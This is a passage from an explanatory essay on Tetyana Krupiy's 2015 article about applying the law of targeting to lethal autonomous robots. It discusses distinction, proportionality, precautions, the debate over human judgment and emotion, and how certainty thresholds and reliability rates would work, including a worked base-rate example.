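# Tetyana Krupiy's "Of Souls, Spirits and Ghosts": Applying the Rules of Targeting to Lethal Autonomous Robots

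## The article's question and the law of targeting

*Of Souls, Spirits and Ghosts* (2015) is a law article by Tetyana (Tanya) Krupiy on how the rules of targeting could be transposed to lethal autonomous robots. Lethal autonomous robots are machines that select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The rules of targeting are the part of international humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought, that governs whom and what an armed force may attack, and by what means. States wrote these rules for human decision-makers, so Krupiy asks what qualities a robot must have to approximate human decision-making in battle. She also proposes a numerical value for how certain an attacker must be about a target, and examines whether using three kinds of robot would comply with the rules.

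The article appeared in June 2015 in the Melbourne Journal of International Law's *Volume 16(1)* (2015). Students at the University of Melbourne edit the journal. In an August notice, *Melbourne Journal of International Law releases Issue 16(1)* (2015), the ILA Reporter pointed readers to the free copy on the journal's website. The article is usually cited as (2015) 16 Melbourne Journal of International Law 145, where 145 is the first page. The LAWS & War Crimes Project's *Bibliography* (2019), a reading list from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, uses this form. Tilburg University's research portal lists pages 2 to 58, which looks like the numbering of an offprint. Krupiy's profile on an international law blog, EJIL: Talk!'s *Tetyana (Tanya) Krupiy*, describes her as a lecturer at Newcastle University with expertise in human rights law, humanitarian law and international criminal law.

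Later writers mostly use the term "autonomous weapon systems". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, defined these in 2014 as weapons that can independently select and attack targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, uses the same definition.

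### Distinction

The rules of targeting are mainly in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. Much of the treaty still binds these states as custom, the unwritten law that develops from what states do and accept as obligatory.

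Under Article 48, the Protocol's "basic rule", the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol treats this rule as the foundation of the codified law of war. Wood (2025) quotes that passage in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, at the start of an account of what distinction requires of autonomous weapons.

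Members of the armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants, and the enemy may attack them. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories. Article 51 forbids targeting civilians except, under its third paragraph, while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. A farmer may lawfully be attacked while firing a mortar at a convoy of soldiers, but not for selling those soldiers bread. The Protocol does not define "direct part", so cases in between, such as a driver bringing shells to the mortar or a lookout with a telephone, require judgment about what the person is doing and how closely it bears on the fighting.

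Combatants can gain protection too. Article 41 prohibits attacks on a person who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because the enemy holds him, because wounds or sickness have left him unable to defend himself, or because he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". He is protected only if he refrains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The attacker therefore has to consider a person's behaviour as well as his uniform, and the rule also covers anyone the attacker *should* have recognised as out of the fight.

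Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. A building, bridge or vehicle is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A munitions factory meets this test, unlike an empty church. Opinions differ on power lines, refineries and railways, which soldiers and civilians share. Whether a bridge is a military objective can change from week to week as the front moves.

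Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. Soldiers could hardly fight if the slightest doubt were enough, but the presumption would protect very few people if it required grave doubt. Human forces have left this to training and judgment. A programmer has to specify a threshold, and Krupiy's numerical proposal addresses that need.

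### Proportionality and the reasonable military commander

An attack on a lawful target may still be unlawful because of the harm it does to civilians nearby. Article 51(5)(b) treats an attack as indiscriminate if it may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 instructs those who plan attacks to apply the same test. Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what could be expected at the time of the decision. A commander who had good grounds to think no civilians were at a barracks does not breach the rule merely because a family was sheltering inside. If the commander expected many civilian deaths for a trivial gain, the attack breaches the rule even if the bomb fails to explode.

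The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) described the difficulty. Some cases are easy. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp because people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing next to an ammunition dump does not make the dump immune from attack. In the cases between these, the committee wrote, the comparison is often between unlike quantities. It listed questions that remain open even for someone determined to apply the rule: what relative values to assign, what to count, over what time and area to count it, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians.

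The committee suggested weighing lives and military advantage as a "reasonable military commander" would. A human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently, and even commanders from different armies would disagree in close cases, but the committee expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate. The committee was advising a prosecutor, so its suggestion did not have the force of a judgment. In 2003, in the trial of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal's judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected. Their test leaves out the military profession and emphasizes information. Both tests compare the decision with that of an imagined person, and neither gives a single correct answer that an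 engineer could program into a machine.

### Precautions in attack

Article 57 sets out the steps for applying the two prohibitions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. They must warn the civilian population where circumstances permit. They, or whoever controls the attack by then, must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

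The word "feasible" leaves room for error. The ICTY committee described the duty to verify targets as high but not absolute. It added that if precautions have worked adequately in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. This allows a targeting process to be judged by its record over many attacks, and a robot's makers could at least try to supply such a record. The attacker still owes a duty to each person in the line of fire, and must presume that person a civilian in case of doubt.

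The treaty's wording shows why Krupiy thought the rules needed transposing for robots. It describes an attacker who *expects* harm, *anticipates* an advantage, *doubts*, *recognises* a surrender, and acts when something becomes *apparent*. Software can assign a probability to each of these, but the diplomats of 1977 had no reason to decide whether a probability of 0.2 counts as "doubt".

Article 57 raises a further difficulty because it assigns the duties to verify and to choose to "those who plan or decide" but does not specify who must cancel an attack. This causes little trouble in a human force, where a pilot or gunner is usually present to see that the facts have changed. But once a commander has sent out a robot that picks its own targets, there may be no person on the scene, and the attack will then be cancelled only if the robot can detect the change.

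### One attack under the three rules

On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched two laser-guided bombs at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia. Both bombs struck a five-carriage passenger train that was crossing the bridge, killing at least ten people and injuring at least 15. The ICTY committee placed the strike among the five most problematic incidents of the campaign.

The first rule to apply is distinction. NATO maintained that the line was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. If so, the bridge's use contributed to military action, and destroying it offered a definite advantage. The passengers were civilians and could not lawfully be targeted, and the committee saw no sign that anyone had deliberately targeted the train.

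Proportionality depends on what the planners expected. They could expect few civilian casualties from attacking an empty bridge in a gorge, and a substantial gain from cutting a supply route. If they had known that a train was due, the calculation would have been quite different, because they would have lost little by waiting for it to pass.

Most of the argument has been about precautions. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that the pilot was many miles away, working from a five-inch screen, and that the train appeared less than a second before impact, too late to divert the first bomb. The pilot came round again and aimed at the other end of the bridge. Smoke and cloud hid the target, and the train had slid forward into the path of the second bomb. By this time the crew knew they had hit a train, so the duty to suspend the attack was clearly at issue. Ekkehard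 Wenz, a German who sent the prosecutor's office a technical report on the cockpit video, disputed the timing and concluded that the person guiding the bombs had considerably longer to react than NATO had implied. The committee nonetheless found that none of the incidents it reviewed required investigation.

A robot in the same position might have done better with the first bomb, because it could have watched the approaches as well as the aim point instead of one spot on a small screen. The second bomb would have been harder. The robot would have had to determine that a mission it had every reason to complete should wait, because there were people in the wrecked carriages and no way to see where the wreck had come to rest. A designer can write that rule for trains on bridges after the event, but it is difficult to provide for cases that nobody has listed.

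### The dispute Krupiy joined

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which became the main text of the campaign for a ban. The organisation argued that the rules of targeting often require human judgment. For example, a soldier who has to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy does so by understanding the intentions behind the person's actions, which Human Rights Watch believed a robot could not do. It also argued that fully autonomous weapons would probably contravene the Martens clause, an old provision that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Its other concern was the loss of protections outside the law. Soldiers sometimes hold back out of compassion, and Human Rights Watch feared that emotionless robots would remove that check and serve repressive rulers well.

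Michael Schmitt, then chairman of the international law department at the United States Naval War College, published a rebuttal in 2013, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*. He and Jeffrey Thurnher extended it in *Out of the Loop* (2013), which described the Human Rights Watch report as a "scathing critique" that had started an important debate. Schmitt mainly argued that his opponents had conflated two legal questions. One is whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, for instance because nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, which Article 51(4) forbids. The other is whether a particular use of a lawful weapon breaks the rules. Using a robot that could not tell soldiers from civilians would be unlawful in a town, but a commander might lawfully send it against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from any shipping lane.

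The text of the Protocol supports him on this. Article 36 obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", which implies that the answer can vary with the setting. But this refutes only the claim that existing law already rules out every such weapon everywhere. Human Rights Watch's example still applies in the places where most civilians are, and Krupiy tries to work out what a machine would need in order to tell the frightened person from the dangerous one there.

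The dispute remains unsettled. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges arguments that rest on a machine's lack of human understanding and compassion, and Wood holds that critics misread what distinction requires. On the other side, *Targeting People* (2019), by the British group Article 36, called for a ban on any use of autonomous weapons against people.

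Krupiy's question can also be set aside. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from a committee of academics who favour arms control for robots, raises the possibility that the rules still bind the human commander, who complies by directing the weapon only against military objectives and accepting that its technical limits may sometimes produce an unintended result. Humans make mistakes too, so distinction cannot reasonably require machines to be perfect. If that is right, a robot does not have to resemble a human decision-maker, but the commander needs to know how often it errs and in what surroundings. Krupiy's reliability rate then matters more than her list of human qualities. Krupiy could reply that a commander who launched the weapon hours earlier cannot feel doubt, recognise what it encounters or suspend the attack on its behalf.

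## Whether targeting judgments need human emotion and values

In the abstract of *Of Souls, Spirits and Ghosts*, Krupiy looks for the qualities that would let a robot "approximate human decision-making". The ILA Reporter summary mentions only the qualities needed to follow the rules of targeting. A machine could conceivably follow those rules without approximating human decision-making, by reaching lawful decisions in a way no human would.

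Much of the debate about these qualities concerns emotion. Those who think emotion is necessary argue that targeting rules require judgments about people, and that these judgments rest on human values. On this view, compassion and some sense of connection to the people on the other side help a soldier judge well, for instance when he has to tell a frightened civilian from one who is taking a direct part in hostilities. A robot making the same judgments would therefore need compassion and this sense of connection, or something that serves the same function. Human Rights Watch put forward much of this argument in 2012.

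The argument can support the legal claim that the rules require a human way of deciding, so a robot that lacks it breaks the law even when it picks the right target. It can also support the prediction that only a human way of deciding will reliably produce lawful results. Treaty text and state practice bear on the legal claim, while the prediction depends on how well people and machines perform. Heller similarly distinguishes between moral critiques of autonomous weapons. Some critics hold that a decision to kill requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice, which no machine can do, however accurate it is. Others expect machines to break the law because they lack human understanding and compassion.

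Two invented cases help distinguish the claims. In one, an armed drone watches a man digging beside a road at two in the morning. Army patrols use the road, and insurgents have mined it before. If he is burying a bomb, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and the drone may lawfully attack him. But he could be a farmer clearing a ditch on his night to receive irrigation water. In the other, an enemy mortar crew on the roof of a block of flats is firing at a column of soldiers. A missile would stop the mortar but probably kill about five residents. Somebody has to decide whether five deaths are excessive in relation to the advantage of protecting the column.

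### Whether the law requires a human judge

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, rejects the claim that the law requires a human to make these judgments. He argues that Article 57, the treaty's list of precautions, sets out rules that "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed" but do not require a human to complete it. He expects that autonomous systems may one day do this analysis as well as people or better. He argues that the legal standard should therefore be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible". Under that standard, if a drone proved better than a sentry at telling farmers from bomb-layers, an army that relied on the sentry would have to justify that choice.

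Jensen's argument does not depend on machines having minds. He includes systems that use machine learning to adjust their decisions but leaves out "cognitive" ones, probably including the brain-emulating robots in Krupiy's third category. He does not cite Krupiy when he surveys the competing views on human judgment. His opponents are the ICRC and the groups that want a ban.

Jensen's main evidence is disagreement among states. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and the parties have not acknowledged that the law requires a human to take part in selecting and engaging targets. Greece and Germany support a degree of human control. The United Kingdom has argued that direct human involvement in every detailed action of a system may be neither practical nor desirable. Paul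 Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, went further in 2019, saying that enhancing human control is not, as such, a purpose of the existing treaties, and that human control can be a useful means of applying the rules but should not become an end in itself. Jensen concludes from this disagreement that no prohibition currently exists.

The evidence shows that states have not agreed on a new rule, but it is much weaker evidence of what they accepted in 1977. Governments that disagree about whether a requirement exists have not agreed that it is absent. The ICRC reads the existing rules as requiring context-specific judgments by those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and it wants any AI system used in an attack to leave combatants able to make those judgments. Jensen also quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the human-centred paradigm a product of the law's history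 with no prior claim to exist. Kurosaki gives a reason to reconsider the paradigm, but he concedes that the law has been human-centred.

The drafting history partly supports both sides. The Swiss delegation complained that the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" might burden junior soldiers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden made similar complaints. According to the ICRC's commentary, a very large majority of delegations nevertheless wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat, where junior officers may have to make grave decisions about civilians. The delegates disagreed about which *people* should bear the duties. Jensen accepts that people bear them and counts those who order autonomous weapons into battle among the people who plan or decide.

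On Jensen's reading, the officer who sent the drone is responsible for the attack on the digging man. The officer must do everything feasible to verify the target, and may use a machine to do it. An opponent can object that the officer has verified the machine and knows nothing about the man. The treaty does not say how direct the link between the person and the target must be. Jensen has shown that it can be less direct than a soldier looking down a rifle sight, but the officer still needs good grounds for trusting the drone to tell whether someone digging at night on that road is a lawful target, and a good record in daylight somewhere else would not be enough.

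The duty of "constant care" in Article 57(1), as worded, does not seem to require an attacker to feel emotion. A driver can take constant care around pedestrians without feeling anything for them. Jensen says that military operators must ensure that an autonomous system can exercise such care, but his examples concern conduct. Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, whom he quotes, would have an autonomous vehicle avoid injuring civilians, and an autonomous aircraft avoid crashing into civilian objects when it loses contact with its operator. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations to which Jensen contributed, treats the duty as continuous and says that it requires awareness of the situation at all times.

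### Whether the commander standard can pass to a machine

Empathy has a firmer place in the standard of the reasonable military commander. *Empathy at War*, a chapter in a book on honest errors in combat, distinguishes asking whether a commander's act was reasonable from asking whether the commander acted as a reasonable military commander would have. The person assessing the act has to take the commander's perspective only to answer the second question.

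Here the judge empathizes with the commander, which does not show that the commander must feel anything for the residents under the mortar. The Hostage Case of 1948, from which the book takes its subtitle, illustrates the difference. The German general Lothar Rendulic had laid waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army. They did not follow as he had feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg thought in hindsight that the destruction had been unnecessary, but it acquitted him on that charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time, and its test did not include compassion for the Norwegians who lost their homes.

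A judge would struggle to do the same for a robot that fired at the mortar crew. The robot's logs might contain images of the roof, its estimate of five deaths and the value its software gave to the column's safety. A judge could check all of that for errors, but asking how the situation *appeared* to the robot may not make sense.

The judge could instead take the perspective of the officer who launched the robot, and ask what that officer knew about the robot, the district and the targets it was likely to meet. This works tolerably well when an officer sends the robot to one building for ten minutes, but badly when it roams a city all day, because the officer never made a judgment about that roof or those residents. Krupiy (2018), in *Regulating a Game Changer*, opposed redefining moral agency to include such weapons, which is consistent with applying the standard to people.

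The standard can also serve as a benchmark for results. Testers could give experienced commanders the information the robot had, ask whether they would have attacked, and compare their answers with the robot's decision. A robot could pass this test without feeling anything, but the test would still rely on human judgment, and it would be useful only to the extent that the commanders agreed. If half of them would fire at the mortar and half would not, the comparison shows only that the case is close.

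### What emotion adds to a judgment

A soldier watching the digging man may draw on several things people loosely call empathy. He may know that farmers in the valley take water in turns and that some turns fall at night. He may imagine himself in the man's place and realize that a bomb-layer probably wouldn't have brought a lantern. He may also care whether the man lives, and so look for an innocent explanation before he fires.

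An engineer could in principle supply the knowledge about irrigation, which is not an emotion. The ability to imagine another person's purposes is harder to reproduce, particularly when nobody has recorded the innocent reason. Suppose the man is burying a dog. A soldier can think of that from ordinary life, but a system trained on past examples of digging may take the shape of the hole and the bundle beside it as signs of a bomb. This is the case's best support for the prediction that only human deciders will get it right. However, it suggests that the decider needs a broad understanding of human life, which a machine might have without any compassion.

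Compassion has a different effect in the example, making the soldier slower to shoot, while fear for the next patrol makes the soldier quicker to. The treaty's presumption of civilian status also favors restraint, and a designer could build it into a robot by programming it to hold its fire below some level of certainty. A robot also has no life to lose, so it could wait until the man walked away from the hole, or fly lower to look. But a programmed threshold depends on the accuracy of the robot's certainty estimate. If the system is wrong about the dog but calculates a high level of certainty, the presumption won't be triggered.

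Values matter more in the mortar case. Software can estimate how many people a missile will kill, but the number does not settle whether the attack is excessive. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist whom Jensen quotes at length, says the rules use terms that look imprecise to a computer scientist, perhaps deliberately, because vagueness leaves room for context and expert judgment. It also lets a commander who must later defend a decision appeal to experience. A system needs precisely labeled examples to learn proportionality, and he thinks that, by design, such labels almost cannot exist. Jensen accepts that there may be technological and conceptual limits but sees no insurmountable legal obstacle in them, which answers the legal claim but leaves the labeling problem unsolved.

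How serious the problem is depends partly on one's view of law. MacIntosh (2016) considers the prospects for handing law to robots under two conceptions of law, which differ over whether it consists of unambiguous rules that are uncontroversial in each application. If it does, the mortar case has an answer that a machine could find. The ICTY committee expected disagreement in close cases, so it did not think proportionality worked that way. MacIntosh also draws on Immanuel Kant to argue that robots can take part in some elements of law and morality only once they can set ends and invest in them emotionally. *Double Elevation* similarly defends a law of war that includes subjectivity, emotion and imagination and cannot be reduced to an algorithm.

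A practical reply is to let people set the values and machines apply them. A commander could forbid the robot to fire at any mortar if it expects more than two civilian deaths. The robot would then hold its fire at the block of flats, and that result would come from the commander's judgment. But military advantage changes. If the mortar were about to hit a field hospital, the commander might accept a higher risk, and if the column had already passed, no deaths at all would be acceptable. The robot must then either request new instructions, which puts a human back in the decision, or revise the value itself. It needs something like its own judgment only if it revises the value. That judgment must include an understanding of why the limit was two, but nobody has shown that it must include feeling.

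### How soldiers decide in practice

Heller argues that the critics compare robots with an imagined soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger out of the decision. He counters with psychological research on how bias, emotion and physical limits distort human decisions, especially in danger. If real soldiers fall far short of this ideal, a robot that also falls short might still spare more civilians than they would.

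There is plenty of historical evidence for his view. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might, and the captain fired. The US Navy's investigators pointed to stress and an unconscious distortion of the data by the crew.

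Emotion contributed both to the My Lai massacre in 1968 and to the one serious attempt to interrupt it. American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers, partly out of a desire for revenge after their company had lost men to mines and booby traps in the weeks before. Robots would not have wanted revenge. But the killing at one spot stopped because a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they kept shooting. Robots instructed to treat everyone in the village as an enemy would have done so, and a robot in Thompson's place would have needed a reason to turn against its own side. An average error rate for human soldiers therefore leaves out part of what an army would lose by replacing them.

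In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) dispute the defence of autonomous weapons as more precise than people and free of the emotion and uncertainty that lead soldiers to break the rules. They argue that systematic killing has long been associated with some of the darkest episodes in history, and they worry that it leads those who kill to see their targets as having less moral worth and to feel less responsible themselves. They answered Heller directly in 2025, and he published a rejoinder. Renic and Schwarz's historical argument is a serious one against the idea that removing emotion also removes atrocity, since organised killers have often been calm. It does not show that a particular autonomous weapon, used against a particular mortar, would do more harm than a nervous gunner.

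*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), another reply to Heller, rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Armies build AI into arrangements in which people and machines share agency and control, so an error may not belong to either alone. The *Vincennes* incident fits this description fairly well. So does an ordinary air strike in an example Jensen borrows from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot is sent to bomb a position that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. The pilot may know little about the target beyond what others have passed on. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, insist that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's indication, without understanding, does not really exercise control. By that standard,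 much of today's targeting already lacks the compassionate human judge described in the argument, and keeping a person in the process is not enough to provide one.

### Discretion to spare a lawful target

One objection would apply even to a machine that followed the rules of targeting better than any soldier. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky defended human discretion in 2025 on the assumption that machines might become that good. The rules mostly limit whom an attacker may attack, and seldom oblige him to attack anyone.

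George Orwell described such a choice in an essay on the Spanish Civil War. He had gone out to snipe at the enemy trenches when a man jumped out of one and ran along the parapet in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a combatant and had not surrendered, so the present rules would not have protected him. Orwell wrote that he did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a "fellow-creature".

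Orwell's sense of connection to the enemy soldier plainly mattered to his decision not to shoot, although it had no part in telling a lawful target from an unlawful one. A robot that fired would have complied with the law, and testers would not have counted the shot as a mistake. An army could program robots to spare soldiers with their trousers down, but Orwell was not following such a rule. Heller's evidence about frightened and biased soldiers does not answer this objection, because soldiers who obey the rules poorly may still sometimes do better than the rules require. The objection is a reason to keep people in decisions that the law would let them hand over to robots, but it does not help to show that robots would break the law. Its weight depends on how often soldiers hold their fire when they could lawfully shoot.

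## Required certainty, reliability and three kinds of robot

Krupiy analyses state practice to propose a numerical value for the certainty that the rule of distinction requires, and she identifies how reliably a lethal autonomous robot would have to function. State practice is a sensible source for this figure because how states act is evidence of how they understand their obligations.

However, states usually describe certainty in words. American soldiers in Iraq in 2003 carried a card that required positive identification before they fired, defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. President Obama's 2013 guidance on drone strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. One analyst might put these at 80% and 95% and another at 70% and 99%, and nothing in the documents would show which was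 right. The administration also presented "near certainty" as a policy that went beyond the law of war, so a number based on it could overstate the legal duty.

A single numerical threshold for certainty probably could not serve for every attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a particular point at which the attacker is "certain enough", and they offer a cognitive framework for uncertainty under the targeting rules. A sentry may have two seconds to decide about a car speeding towards a checkpoint. A planner who wants to bomb a parked lorry can watch it for a week, so he must do more to meet the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. A programmer would therefore probably need several thresholds and a way of choosing among them.

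Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects armies to adopt such figures whether or not the law requires them. Software cannot apply open-ended legal terms, so a state that delegates part of targeting to AI has to convert them into technical parameters. He thinks the present standard, a reasonable commander acting in good faith, will probably be replaced by statistical certainty, with the required probabilities set in advance. This might produce a separate body of rules for machines, but Vestner finds it more plausible that human commanders who work with these systems will come to decide in the same way.

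A written parameter has the advantage that a lawyer can inspect it. A ministry that sets the threshold at 95% has accepted that, if the software's estimates are right, up to one in twenty of the people attacked will be civilians, and somebody can ask the minister to defend this. However, Vestner's forecast concerns how armies will apply the law. If they all settle on 95% because a supplier chose it as the default, the figure may come to look reasonable even though no government has argued for it.

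### Certainty about one person and reliability over many

Required certainty is how sure an attacker must be that a particular person is a lawful target, while a reliability rate describes a system's record over many cases. The two figures can differ greatly.

Suppose a town has 2,000 adults, 100 of whom are fighters. A robot correctly classifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. It flags 95 of the 100 fighters, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 1,900 civilians, or 95 people. A person it flags is therefore as likely to be a civilian as a fighter.

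The odds that someone the robot flags is a fighter equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the robot flags a fighter divided by the chance that it flags a civilian. Here the odds beforehand are 1 to 19 and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so the odds become even. Certainty of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which would require a ratio of 361. A robot equally accurate with both groups would need an accuracy of 361/362, or about 99.7%.

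| Invented setting | Accuracy with each group | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town with 100 fighters and 1,900 civilians | 95% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| The same town | 99.7% | about 100 | about 5 | 95% |
| Front line with 1,900 fighters and 100 civilians | 95% | 1,805 | 5 | 99.7% |

The robot that is no better than a coin toss in the town would meet a demanding standard at the front with the same software. An overall accuracy score can mislead even more, because a robot that classified everyone in the town as a civilian would be correct for 95% of the people there without ever identifying a fighter.

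A second sensor could raise certainty. If it were also 95% accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's, the people flagged by both would include about 90 fighters and five civilians, so the certainty that any one of them was a fighter would be about 95%. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a man carrying a long spade on his shoulder may look like a rifleman on both camera and radar. The designer could instead make the robot flag fewer people, which would spare civilians but let more fighters go.

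Proving high accuracy also takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a robot wrongly flags fewer than 0.3% of civilians, testers would need about 1,000 trial encounters with civilians in which the robot made no mistakes. The trials would also have to resemble conditions in the town, and soldiers acting as farmers on a training ground might not walk, dress or carry tools as farmers do.

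*Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* recommends special technical standards of reliability for autonomous weapons, above all for distinction and proportionality. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) faults critics of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure that anyone can easily derive. The example of the invented town supports that criticism, which applies equally to a manufacturer who advertises a 95% success rate. Any rate that Krupiy's method yields would need to come with a description of the people among whom the robot will operate.

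### Error rates when people and machines decide together

States have not agreed on how many errors are too many. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, her reply to Heller, Marta Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds no settled answer. She considers avoiding false positives, such as a civilian flagged as a fighter, arguably no more important than avoiding false negatives, because the law balances humanity against military necessity. A commander planning a campaign may well agree. When a robot is targeting an individual, however, the presumption of civilian status makes avoiding false positives more important, since it requires the attacker to risk sparing a fighter rather than attacking a civilian.

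Bo also points out that nobody has good statistics on how often human soldiers choose the wrong target. Without them, Heller cannot show that machines would do better, and his opponents cannot show that they would do worse. Krupiy needs these statistics too if her figure is based on what soldiers achieve in practice, but not if her figure is a legal requirement, because a robot can be held to that however soldiers perform.

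Bo does not separate human errors from machine errors, because engineers choose the training data, workers label it, and officers act on the result. Her chief example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. A source told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he and his colleagues had often been a "rubber stamp", taking about 20 seconds per person, only to check that the target was male. Such a check catches only mistakes visible at a glance, so the officer and the machine together probably had an error rate close to the machine's alone.

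The magazine also reported that the army had checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found 90% correct, and that the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. The reported 90% measures certainty about people already flagged, so it is more useful to an attacker than the robot's 95% in the invented town. But it is certainty about links to an armed group, which do not by themselves make someone a lawful target.

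Bo cites the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who would not accept even 99.9% reliability from a military that could not explain how its system applied the law in the remaining cases. A reliability rate does not show when a robot will err. A robot that errs at random once in a thousand times is different from one that errs whenever it meets a man on crutches, because a commander who knows about the second problem can keep the robot away from hospitals.

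### Whether distinction sets a standard for the weapon

Wood would have the commander consider the question from the start. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* he argues, much as Schmitt did, that distinction governs uses of weapons. How confident a commander can be in a robot determines where he may send it, so he may send a less predictable robot to fewer places.

Wood tests this with an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work inside, and an office block stands next door. He stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver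 for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and must prefer it to the bomb, since the duty to minimise civilian harm applies to the choice of weapons.

One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone aims at her. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks. The drone "executes processes" for a commander whose target is the command centre and whose intention is the same with either weapon.

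His example poses a problem for a fixed threshold. Suppose the drone shoots the 40 soldiers in the building and, by mistake, four civilians. About 91% of the people it shoots are lawful targets. A rule requiring 95% certainty about each person would forbid the drone, and an attacker who still had the right to destroy the building could use the bomb instead, which kills more civilians. A sensible numerical rule would have to account for what the attacker will do if he cannot use the robot.

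Wood's conclusion, though, depends on the target being a command centre. The commander then has a single military objective, and can estimate the deaths in advance and compare them with a known alternative. A robot that patrols a district all day has no such single objective, and if it merely executes processes, nobody is left to verify whether the woman with the mop is a soldier.

### Robots on a fixed algorithm

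Krupiy examines whether armies could comply with the rules of targeting while using three kinds of robot: those that run on a fixed algorithm, those that learn from exposure to battlefield scenarios, and those that emulate how a human brain works. The ILA Reporter described this as an analysis of their "current employment", but no army had a brain-emulating robot in 2015. Official definitions of autonomous weapons, several of which Sari (2026) collects, would cover all three kinds, even though their software reaches decisions in different ways.

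A robot that runs on a fixed algorithm compares what its sensors detect with conditions its makers set beforehand, and attacks when the match is good enough. An anti-radiation missile, for example, detects a radar's emissions and flies towards them. According to Article 36, a system used against people could detect contours, features or gestures that serve as "proxy indicators" for human beings.

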